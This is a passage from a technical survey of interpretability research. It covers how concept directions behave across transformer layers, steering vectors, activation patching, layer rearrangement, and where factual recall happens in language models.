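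Henry measured the effect of deletion mainly by how well the activations still separated the two groups of texts. Removing the difference between the two groups' averages necessarily reduces their separation at that layer, so only the effect in later layers is informative. In a small test of the models' next-word predictions, deleting a direction at its peak had no more effect than deleting it at a comparison layer. None of the seven predictions Henry published in advance held up, including one that deletion would work best in the middle of a zone. The cosines are more useful than the theory built around them.

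Nabi (2026) found in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that a probe for the difference between reasoning and recall can keep working even when its direction changes a great deal. The experiment compared the same layer before and after training, not different layers. Nabi recorded the activations of Qwen3-0.6B on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, then did the same for a version of the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others to the same question.

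In the original model, a single direction separated the mathematics problems from the factual questions with 99.75 percent accuracy at the best layer. After GRPO, a new probe was 99.5 percent accurate. But the old and new directions for the same layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, falling to 0.17 near layer 15. We could not have detected this change from the accuracy of the refitted probes alone.

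A researcher who refits a probe at each layer can make the same mistake. Low cosines are also harder to interpret when a task is this easy, because many directions can separate the groups. In the middle layers of the original model, the difference of means and the weights of a trained probe both classified almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them fell to about 0.73. To rule out this kind of disagreement, a study of drift should apply the old direction directly to the new activations and compare directions estimated from separate halves of the data at one layer.

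Nabi's direction also may not represent reasoning or recall. A classifier that used only word frequencies was 96 percent accurate, so much of what the probe detects may be the vocabulary of mathematics.

### Why the middle layers are clearest

The theorems about linear structure apply to the final layer, but experiments usually find the clearest concept directions in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment and toxic language in which probing and steering worked best in the middle of the model and less well towards the end. Probes for places and dates improve until about halfway through the model and then level off.

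The theorems and the experiments concern different information. The final layer has to represent the next token in a form that the unembedding can read. At "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the next token is "is", and the tower's location does little to help predict it. The location may be useful at later positions, but attention heads there can read it only from the vectors that earlier layers produced at "Tower". After the last attention sublayer, no other position can use the information at "Tower", so the model could overwrite the location there without losing accuracy.

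The Jacobian lens gives different readings in the middle layers than in the last few. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence containing the word "crookedly". Partway through that word, the top reading was "orange" across a range of middle layers, but it switched to the rest of the word in the last few layers. Across many texts, the top reading also tended to stay the same from one token to the next in the middle layers and to change more quickly in the last layers.

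In the first layers, a probe can't find the location because the model hasn't yet recognized the subject.

These explanations predict a rise and then a fall, but they don't show that the representation is more linear in the middle. A probe may do better there only because more of the information is present. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at every layer would help show whether the middle layers contain more information or represent it more linearly, since only a gap between the probes would indicate that information is stored nonlinearly. Steering can also become weaker near the end because there are fewer layers left for the added vector to affect.

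The best layer for finding a direction also depends on the concept in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Henry found the clearest separation for negation at layer 13 and for credibility at layer 45, so testing only the middle layer would miss the best direction for both.

### Models with several parallel streams

All of these comparisons assume that each token has one vector at each depth. Hyper-connections, the family of designs that includes DeepSeek's mHC, instead give each token several parallel streams that exchange content between layers.

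Suppose a model has two streams, with projections onto the Paris direction of 4 and 0. If the mixing step gives each stream three quarters of its own content and a quarter of the other's, the projections become 3 and 1. A researcher who followed only the first stream would conclude that a quarter of the content had disappeared, although the average is still 2. The layer that writes "Paris" could also matter more in this design, because a later layer that reads mainly from the second stream would receive little along the Paris direction before the mixing step and more after it. Any claim about a direction in such a model therefore has to specify which stream or combination of streams it refers to.

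## Changing directions and rearranging layers in a running model

A concept's direction can differ between two layers and still affect the output at both, or it can stay the same and have no effect. Researchers test this by editing the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. They can also change which layers act on the stream, and in what order, instead of editing the stream itself.

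### Adding, removing and swapping

Take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) again, and a token whose vector h is (2, 1), so its projection onto u is 2. Steering adds a multiple of u to h. Projecting out removes whatever h has along u:

h − (h · u) u = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

To swap, the researcher runs a second prompt, measures its projection onto u, and gives the first prompt the same projection. If the second prompt's projection is −3, then

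h + (−3 − 2) u = (2, 1) − (3, 4) = (−1, −3)

The projection onto the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 1 before and after. To swap the part of h in a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions, we can make those directions the columns of a matrix V and replace h with h − VVᵀh + VVᵀh′, where h′ is the second prompt's vector.

Swapping is the closest of the three to normal operation, because the new value is one the model produced for a real prompt. Steering can push a projection further than any text would. Removal sets the projection to zero, which is also abnormal if its usual value is near 5.

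### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used all three methods on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. They found their directions from template reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", then swapped the projection onto each direction between positive and negative reviews at a single layer.

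In Pythia-1.4B, a direction trained to make these swaps work reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words on every template review and on 53.5 percent of real film reviews. The difference of means reversed it on 82 percent of the template reviews but only 17 percent of the real ones, and a random direction had almost no effect on either. Training two directions instead of one lowered the figure for real reviews to 49 percent, and training three lowered it to 39 percent, probably because the extra directions fitted details of the templates.

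The swaps made near the middle of the model carried over best to real reviews. But Tigges and colleagues fitted a separate direction at each layer, so this result doesn't show that one direction works at every layer.

Their study of negation comes closer to testing that. In the sentence "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" is negative by itself but positive in context. They took a sentiment direction from the first layer of GPT-2 small and followed the residual stream's projection onto it through later layers. In 96 percent of 27 such examples, the projection at the negated word changed sign between layers 1 and 10. The first-layer direction therefore still gave sensible sentiment readings nine layers later.

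The same result suggests that depth matters even when the direction doesn't change. Some intermediate layers change the sentiment at "doubt" to account for "don't". If we made the word positive before those layers, they might turn it negative again, while the same edit after them would last.

The effect also depends on which tokens we change. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model had gathered information about the preceding phrase there.

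In stories about who loves or hates parties, the model depended more on such summaries when more irrelevant text followed each statement. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each one, changes at the full stops had 15 percent more effect than changes at the statements themselves. Once attention heads have copied information from a word to other positions, an edit at the original word comes too late to affect the copies. We would expect the same for edits at "Tower".

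### Steering towards Rome

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors from as few as two prompts. For one vector, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and took the difference between the residual stream vectors at the input of layer 24. They multiplied this difference by ten and added it at the same layer while the model read "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to".

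Without the vector, the model continued with the Place de la Concorde in Paris. With it, the model named the Vatican and described Rome's architecture and the dome of St. Peter's. This is thin evidence that the vector edited the tower's location, because Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of three samples, and the vector may just make the model write about Rome. To tell the difference, we would have to add the same vector to a prompt about the Louvre and check that the model still placed the Louvre in Paris.

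Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made over 90 percent of the generated texts mention weddings, compared with about 2 percent normally. The vector made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions for other sentences. It also had a negligible effect on a test with 29,774 general-knowledge sentences. Placing the word "weddings" before each sentence instead helped almost as much with the related sentences but made the model noticeably worse on the others, so the vector does something different from adding a word to the prompt.

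### Which layer to steer

The wedding vector already worked at the first layer. Its effect grew until layer 6 of 48 and then declined.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that the effect peaked at a later layer. They used many pairs of prompts that differed only in the final answer letter to a multiple-choice question, and averaged the differences between the stream vectors at that letter. They then added this average to the stream at every token after the user's prompt. Across seven behaviours, the most effective layer was usually 13 or close to it in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which has 32 layers, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40.

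Projections of the activations suggest why the effect was low in early layers. The examples began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model, often suddenly from one layer to the next. A vector computed before that point would mostly encode which letter the prompt ended with. Researchers have also reported that a single direction strongly affects whether chat models decline requests.

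In both studies, a vector works at many layers, but the size of its effect depends heavily on the layer. This counts against the idea that the layer is unimportant, even on the loose reading. It is weaker evidence about the strict reading, because each layer's vector was computed from that layer's own activations.

Turner and colleagues tested moving vectors between layers of GPT-2 XL on a small scale. They took the difference between the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" at several points in the model and added it at layer 20. The difference taken from layer 20 itself made the text clearly angrier. The difference between the two words' embeddings had at most a very small effect. The difference taken from the input of layer 2 had an intermediate effect, with some samples hostile and others friendly.

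The researchers concluded that the first two layers compute much of what makes a vector usable. However, the transplanted vectors may have failed partly because they were too short. Residual stream vectors in GPT-2 XL are much shorter in early layers than in later ones, with a large jump in length between layers 0 and 2. The test also relied on reading a few samples, so it gives only weak evidence that layers 0 and 20 use different directions for anger.

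Some vectors fail even at the layer they come from. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" worked in GPT-2 XL, but "Love" minus a blank prompt didn't. Turner and colleagues also used the difference between two sentences to try to teach the model to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase. The model produced garbled text and didn't follow the rule. A vector seems better suited to making a topic or tone more likely than to adding a new link between a word and a response. Vectors may have the same trouble adding facts, which link a subject to an object.

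Panickssery and colleagues had mixed results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. Adding the steering vector should have raised this probability but lowered it to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56. The method worked as intended for hallucination, where adding the vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78 and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42.

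### Why later layers need stronger vectors

Because of normalization, a vector of fixed length has less influence later in the model, where the stream is usually longer.

Suppose the stream vector has length n and we add s units along a direction perpendicular to it. The new length is √(n² + s²), so after division by the length, the reading along our direction is

s / √(n² + s²)

With s = 5 and n = 20, this is 0.24. If the stream's length n grows to 200, it falls to 0.025. To get 0.24 again we need s = 50, so the strength s has to grow in proportion to the stream's length.

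Computing a new steering vector at each layer usually accounts partly for the size of the stream vectors there, because differences between stream vectors tend to grow with the vectors themselves. A steering vector moved from another layer keeps its original size, so a fair comparison has to rescale it. Otherwise we can't tell whether it failed because the later layers don't read its direction or because it was too weak.

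The formula also shows why strong steering damages text. With n = 20 and s = 100, normalization shrinks everything that was already in the stream to about a fifth of its usual size. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the model's answers worse. When Turner and colleagues multiplied one wedding vector by 100, the model still wrote about weddings, but in broken sentences. Even their successful sentiment vectors made the OPT model's text two to three times worse on a measure of fluency.

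### Changes of direction and changes of length

Adding a vector generally changes both the direction and the length of the stream vector. Vardhan and Teja (2026) separated these changes in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*. In Pythia-410M, they either rotated each stream vector without changing its length or scaled it without changing its direction. They chose the amounts so that both changes moved the vector the same distance, δ.

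For a vector of length 20 and δ = 5, scaling means multiplying by 0.75 or 1.25. The matching rotation has an angle of

arccos(1 − δ² / (2 × 20²)) = arccos(0.969) ≈ 14°

They applied these changes to every token at each of layers 8 to 15, with rotations towards random directions.

Rotation harmed next-token prediction far more than scaling did. With δ = 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368, about 43 times as much as scaling. With δ = 5, rotation raised it by 3.76 and scaling by 0.70. This fits the view that information lies in directions. The result also follows partly from the architecture, because the next sublayer divides by the vector's length and so receives nearly the same input after scaling. Scaling matters mainly because it changes the size of what is already in the stream relative to later contributions.

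Vardhan and Teja also tested how often the model preferred sentences in which the subject and verb agree. Here the order reversed, and scaling did more damage than rotation. With δ = 5, scaling lowered accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 percent, while rotation lowered it only to 87.9 percent. The vector's length correlated weakly (0.14) with a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, and scaling mostly destroyed that correlation. Vardhan and Teja suggest that this loss explains the errors, but because the correlation was so weak to begin with, other causes may also have contributed.

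Vardhan and Teja also tested three models from other families. In OPT-1.3B, rotation again harmed prediction more than changes of length did. In TinyLlama-1.1B, small changes of length did about five times as much harm as rotations of the same size. Vardhan and Teja suspect the type of normalization matters, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and the others use LayerNorm. But RMSNorm also divides by the length, so this can't be the whole explanation, and the models differ in other ways too.

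This means there may be no single correct way to adjust a steering vector's strength when comparing layers. In Pythia, it would make sense to turn the residual stream by the same angle at each layer. In TinyLlama, two changes with equal angles could still differ in effect because they change the stream's length by different amounts.

### Narrow channels between heads

Steering vectors for topics and tone affect much of the model at once. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) instead looked for the directions through which one attention head in GPT-2 small passes information to another.

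The experiment started with sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found an attention head in layer 9 that copies a name to the end of the prompt, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 that stop it from copying the repeated name, "John". The four heads must write something to the residual stream that the copying head reads.

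An attention head writes to the stream through a matrix that splits into 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Merullo and colleagues measured how well the output of each part matched the input of the copying head. This measure was much clearer for single parts than for whole heads, where it was too noisy to pick out the pairs known to interact. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's 64 parts.

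They then replaced the output of an inhibition head with a vector along that part's output direction. Vectors at one end of this line made the copying head ignore the first name in the sentence, and vectors at the other end made it ignore the second. The vector encodes only the name's position, so the same vector can suppress "John" in one prompt and "Mary" in another.

Swapping this small part of the stream between prompts removed 97.5 percent of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names, but changed which name the model preferred in only 35 percent of cases. Subspace swaps can give misleading results, so it is useful to compare these figures with those from other methods. On the same two measures, a baseline from earlier work scored −8 and 0 percent, and a vector optimized directly for the task scored 111.5 and 45.1 percent.

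One direction is enough for two names but not for longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated the list in a different order with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. They built a three-dimensional subspace from the inhibition heads' directions and found that setting the stream to different regions of it made the copying head attend to different places in the list. With three objects, setting the stream to the right region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent. With around ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, and the intervention helped less.

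This is strong evidence that a small subspace can carry a specific message between layers, but some communication seems to need a larger one. Merullo and colleagues found no such small subspace between the heads that record the previous token and the heads that use this record to continue a repeated sequence. The connection is still strong, since Wang found that one head in layer 4 that records the previous token was the best-matched earlier head for every one of those later heads. The message may use more than one or two directions.

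### Why a deletion may not last

Removing a direction may have no effect even if the model uses it, because a later layer may write the same information again.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer at a time in a language model answering factual prompts. A later layer often increased its contribution to the right answer and made up for part of the loss. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would encourage such backups. The result supports the loose reading of the claim that it doesn't matter which layer writes the information, since more than one layer can supply the answer. However, the later layer could still be writing along a different direction from the disabled one.

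Normalization can produce a similar effect without any response from a later layer. For example, a stream vector of (6, 8) normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 8), which normalizes to (0, 1). The normalized second coordinate grows by a quarter only because the vector is shorter. If both coordinates favoured "Paris", this growth would offset part of the deletion's effect.

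Redundancy also hides the importance of single components. Wang froze the five heads in GPT-2 small that researchers had identified as continuing repeated sequences, and the model lost 60.8 percent of that ability. Freezing those five together with 25 closely connected heads destroyed nearly all of it, although most of the 25 had little effect one at a time.

Researchers can remove a direction at every layer to prevent it from returning, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment and Wang did for the two directions involved in copying. This shows how much the model depends on the direction overall, but not which layer's use of it matters. It can also do a lot of general damage to the model.

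In GPT-2 small, deleting Wang's two directions removed 92.3 percent of the copying ability and raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, so the probability of the right token fell about fivefold on average. Deleting the two coordinates with the largest values, 447 and 138, removed only 57.5 percent of the ability and raised the loss by 4.2, so Wang's directions were much more selective than single coordinates in this model. But in Pythia-2.8B, deleting Wang's directions raised the loss by 9.7, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 16,000. A model in that state can do very little, so its failure to copy is weaker evidence of what those directions do. In GPT-Neo, deleting even two random directions removed 60 to 98 percent of the ability, and Wang left the model out of the comparison.

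### Deleting and swapping layers

The residual stream makes it possible to skip a layer. The next layer then receives the input that the skipped layer would have received.

We can also work out when two neighbouring layers can trade places. Let h stand for the stream vectors of all the tokens, and let f(h) and g(h) be what the two layers add. In the normal order, the result is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

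and after the swap it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If layers f and g each add the same thing to the residual stream h whether or not the other has run first, applying them in either order gives h + f(h) + g(h). Swapping them does harm only to the extent that one layer's output depends on the other's.

In the earlier example with two coordinates, layer 1 writes "Paris" and layer 2 then adds evidence for France, so the stream goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2) to (4, 2). If we swap the layers, layer 2 adds nothing because the stream doesn't contain "Paris" yet. Layer 1 then writes "Paris", and the final vector is (1, 2). The model still places the tower in Paris but no longer in France. The order of the layers therefore matters even though they still share the same directions.

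In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several families of models. Most models kept 72 to 95 percent of their next-token accuracy without further training, and models with more layers were more robust. Changes to the first and last layers were the main exceptions. So a middle layer can usually still work when the stream is missing one layer's contribution or received it in a different order.

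In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues made larger changes to Llama 2 models and BERT. They skipped several middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, or ran them in parallel and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually, which suggests that the middle layers represent information in much the same way. Changing the order hurt performance more on tasks that needed mathematics or several steps of reasoning. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of one of them was much worse than skipping them, so these layers do different work even though they share a representation.

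In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 2 to 6 connect strongly to heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 read little from one another. If these connections matter in practice, swapping neighbouring layers should disrupt the attention heads less in layers 7 to 11 than in layers 2 to 6.

Meng and colleagues hold that layers can trade places, while Hase and colleagues point out that arbitrary rearrangement does great damage. The experiments also help to reconcile these claims. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the model leaves nearly every other pair of layers in its usual order, but a complete shuffle can put a layer that recognizes the subject after the layers that depend on its output.

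However, average accuracy on ordinary text is a weak test of stored facts. Predicting most tokens depends on grammar and nearby words, so a model could lose a layer and keep 95 percent of its accuracy, yet no longer give the correct location of the Eiffel Tower.

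## Evidence that factual recall happens in particular layers

The main evidence that knowledge sits in particular layers comes from studies of single facts. In these studies, researchers trace how the model processes individual prompts and look for the components that supply the answer.

### MLPs as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called the input pattern of each MLP neuron a key and its output vector a value. Leaving out a constant term, they write the output of an MLP with n neurons as

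MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the MLP's input, each k is a key, each v is a value, and f sets negative numbers to zero.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that best matched the neuron's key (its input weights). They found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 matched passages ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 matched passages ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 matched passages about television shows. Simple patterns such as a shared last word were most common in layers 1 to 9, while patterns of topic and meaning were most common in layers 10 to 16.

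Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by applying the model's final readout to each one and comparing its top word with the word that followed the best-matching passage. The two words almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for random guessing. They suggest that lower layers may not use the same space as the final readout. This would fit the later evidence that a word's direction changes with depth.

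Different layers therefore store different memories, as the layer view predicts. But most of these patterns were not facts. Single neurons also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical passage activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. Researchers still use the key-value description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

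### Tracing a fact through the model

Causal tracing tests which activations matter for a particular fact. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The first run is normal, and they record every activation. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 in this run.

The second run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer identify the subject. Suppose the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The third run uses the same noise but replaces one activation with its value from the first run, for example the stream vector at "Tower" after layer 15. The later layers then continue from this mixture of clean and noisy activations. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.5, restoring that one vector has recovered 0.4 of the 0.7 that the noise removed. Repeating the third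 run for every token and layer maps where restoration helps.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoration helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the stream vector at this subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLP outputs instead of the whole vector, the effect at the same token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

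Restoring the stream vector at layer 15 also restores the contributions of all earlier layers, so the peak there doesn't by itself show that layer 15 stores the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the stream vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this pattern.

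This suggests that a clean vector at "Tower" in the lowest layers is not enough, because the middle MLPs still have to turn it into something the rest of the model can use. After that, the later MLPs at that token matter much less. The test supports a range of layers rather than a single one, and Meng and colleagues expected the MLPs within this range to be interchangeable.

### Effects of the noise and the number of layers restored

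The sharpness of the middle-layer peak depends on how the experiment corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The effect of the MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

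Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts components unrelated to the fact, because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. They found signs of this in GPT-2 small's name-copying heads. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, these heads normally put 58 percent of their attention on the right name. When noise hid the repeated name, they put 26 percent on the right name and 21 percent on the other.

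The two methods may also measure different things. When the prompt says "the Colosseum", the model still represents a famous European landmark, so restoration only has to supply which one. After noise, restoration has to supply everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark. The larger peak with noise may therefore include general recognition of the subject as well as recall of its location.

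Another problem is that Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each MLP separately and adding up the effects. Joint restoration gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum for groups of three, five and ten layers respectively. Restoring single layers gave a weak peak.

The importance of the subject's last token depends partly on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise and measured the probability of the right answer, the MLP effects at the last subject token added up to 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens. When they instead measured the difference between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by that measure.

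Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the original results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Meng and colleagues also report that their findings held under different noise settings, although this doesn't rule out a problem common to all noise. The extra effect of restoring several layers could also be real if the MLPs work together, but then the evidence applies to the group, and we can't assign the fact to its central layer.

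### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that doesn't rely on noise in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 prompts it had completed correctly, and identified three steps in factual recall.

In the first step, MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers applied the model's final readout to the vector at that token and counted how many of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early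 MLPs at this token reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

The other two steps bring information to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to other tokens over a range of layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is located in", reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60 percent, in higher layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first, then use it to get the right property from the subject.

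Attention heads do more than copy in this last step. When the researchers applied the final readout to the subject's vector before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. In 68.2 percent of prompts, some attention sublayer then wrote to the last token a vector whose top word was the model's answer. MLPs at the last token did this in only 31.3 percent of prompts.

Some of the knowledge may also be in the attention weights. When attention supplied the answer, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer in 30 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Part of what the model knows would then be in much later layers than the MLPs that Meng and colleagues identified.

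Geva and colleagues emphasize early MLPs, while Meng and colleagues emphasize middle ones, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because the middle layer Meng and colleagues highlight, layer 15 of 48, is less than a third of the way through the model.

The direction view and the layer view both imply that an edit at "Tower" has to come before these heads read the subject's vector. The views differ on whether the layers before that point are interchangeable, and experiments that disable ten MLPs at a time can't settle that question.

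### Adding up partial answers

Factual recall may not happen in any one place in the model. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", using a small set of handwritten facts and mainly Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head contributed directly to the score of each possible answer, and which tokens that contribution came from.

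Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of several of its properties, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For example, one head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. Other heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both. The MLPs at the last token also raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one.

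Together, these contributions can single out an answer that none of them singles out alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has a score of 4 and the others have 2. If these were the only three words, softmax would give "Italy" a probability of about 79 percent, even though each group of heads raised another word's score by the same amount.

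The layers are not interchangeable, even though their contributions add up in the residual stream. A relation head has no information about the Colosseum, so it can't replace a subject head.

Chughtai and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of why models trained on "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A". They propose that training on the first sentence strengthens the components that produce B when the model reads A, but producing A from B requires other components, so the weights would store the fact in only one direction. They regard their evidence for this as suggestive.

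Even the lookup at the subject seems to involve several layers. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) examined how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They say this needs something like a lookup table, since a name usually gives no clue to the sport. They extracted a network of five MLP layers from the model, which turned the combined tokens of a name into a linear representation of the sport. The network was 86 percent accurate on a filtered set of athletes.

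The researchers then tried to work out how individual neurons implement the table, and considered the attempt mostly a failure. They showed that five layers together were enough, but could not show how the facts were divided among them.

### Questions that need two facts

If only some layers hold the weights for a fact, a model might need the fact after those layers have run. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono.

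To find out when each name becomes available, they inserted stream vectors into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first became readable at the end of "Imagine" around layer 9 on average, for questions the model answered correctly. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt around layer 14. For questions the model got wrong despite knowing both facts separately, these averages were about 12 and 17. The averages cover only cases in which the method could read the name. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate name appeared slightly earlier on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

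Biran and colleagues then tried to correct the wrong answers by back-patching. They recorded one token's stream vector at a later layer, ran the prompt again, and used it to replace the same token's vector at an earlier layer. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had got wrong.

Suppose that only layers 5 to 12 can turn "John Lennon" into "Yoko Ono", and that "John Lennon" first appears in the stream after layer 14. The stream then represents Lennon along the right directions, but no remaining layer can look up the answer. Moving the vector back to the input of layer 5 lets the MLPs that hold the fact retrieve it. This move would be unnecessary if every layer could do the same lookup.

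Back-patching is better evidence than tracing that layers aren't interchangeable, because it gives the same vector to different layers and the result depends on the layer. It is mainly evidence that upper layers can't replace lower ones, since it doesn't show that neighbouring layers in the lower half differ from each other.

The success rates probably overstate the effect. Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes could be luck. Moving a vector back to an earlier layer also gives the model more layers to finish any computation, so a repair doesn't necessarily mean that the upper layers lacked the fact.

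The repairs also provide some evidence that some directions stay stable across layers. An early layer can use a vector from a later one only if both represent John Lennon similarly enough. So the layers seem to share at least part of a representation while differing in which facts they can retrieve from it.

### Knowledge neurons

The most specific version of the layer view places each fact in a few neurons. Dai and colleagues claimed in 2022 that two to five MLP neurons, usually in the top layers, are enough to locate a fact. They called these knowledge neurons and found that switching them off made the right answer less likely.

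Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Switching off the second neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. These interventions changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In earlier tests on facts, editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

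Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about what to call knowledge. Under either definition, an MLP that reliably writes "Paris" when it reads "Eiffel Tower" is relevant to where recall happens. If many components contribute to an answer, as Chughtai and colleagues found, switching off a few neurons should rarely change it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a few neurons hold a fact than against the claim that MLPs do.

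Their objection to causal tracing is harder to answer. When they traced individual prompts, many facts didn't show the separate early and late sites that Meng and colleagues had reported. An average over 1,000 facts can have two clear peaks even if many of the individual facts don't. The methods also give different depths. Dai and colleagues placed facts near the top of BERT, and Meng and colleagues placed them in the middle of GPT-2, but these are different kinds of model. BERT can use words on both sides of a gap, while GPT-2 can use only the words before it.

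### Recall in newer models

Recent accounts still often give MLPs the main role. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes them as the primary place where models recall facts, but it bases this on studies from 2023.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares how blocking attention or MLP sublayers affects factual recall in several families of models, and reports more variety than earlier work did.

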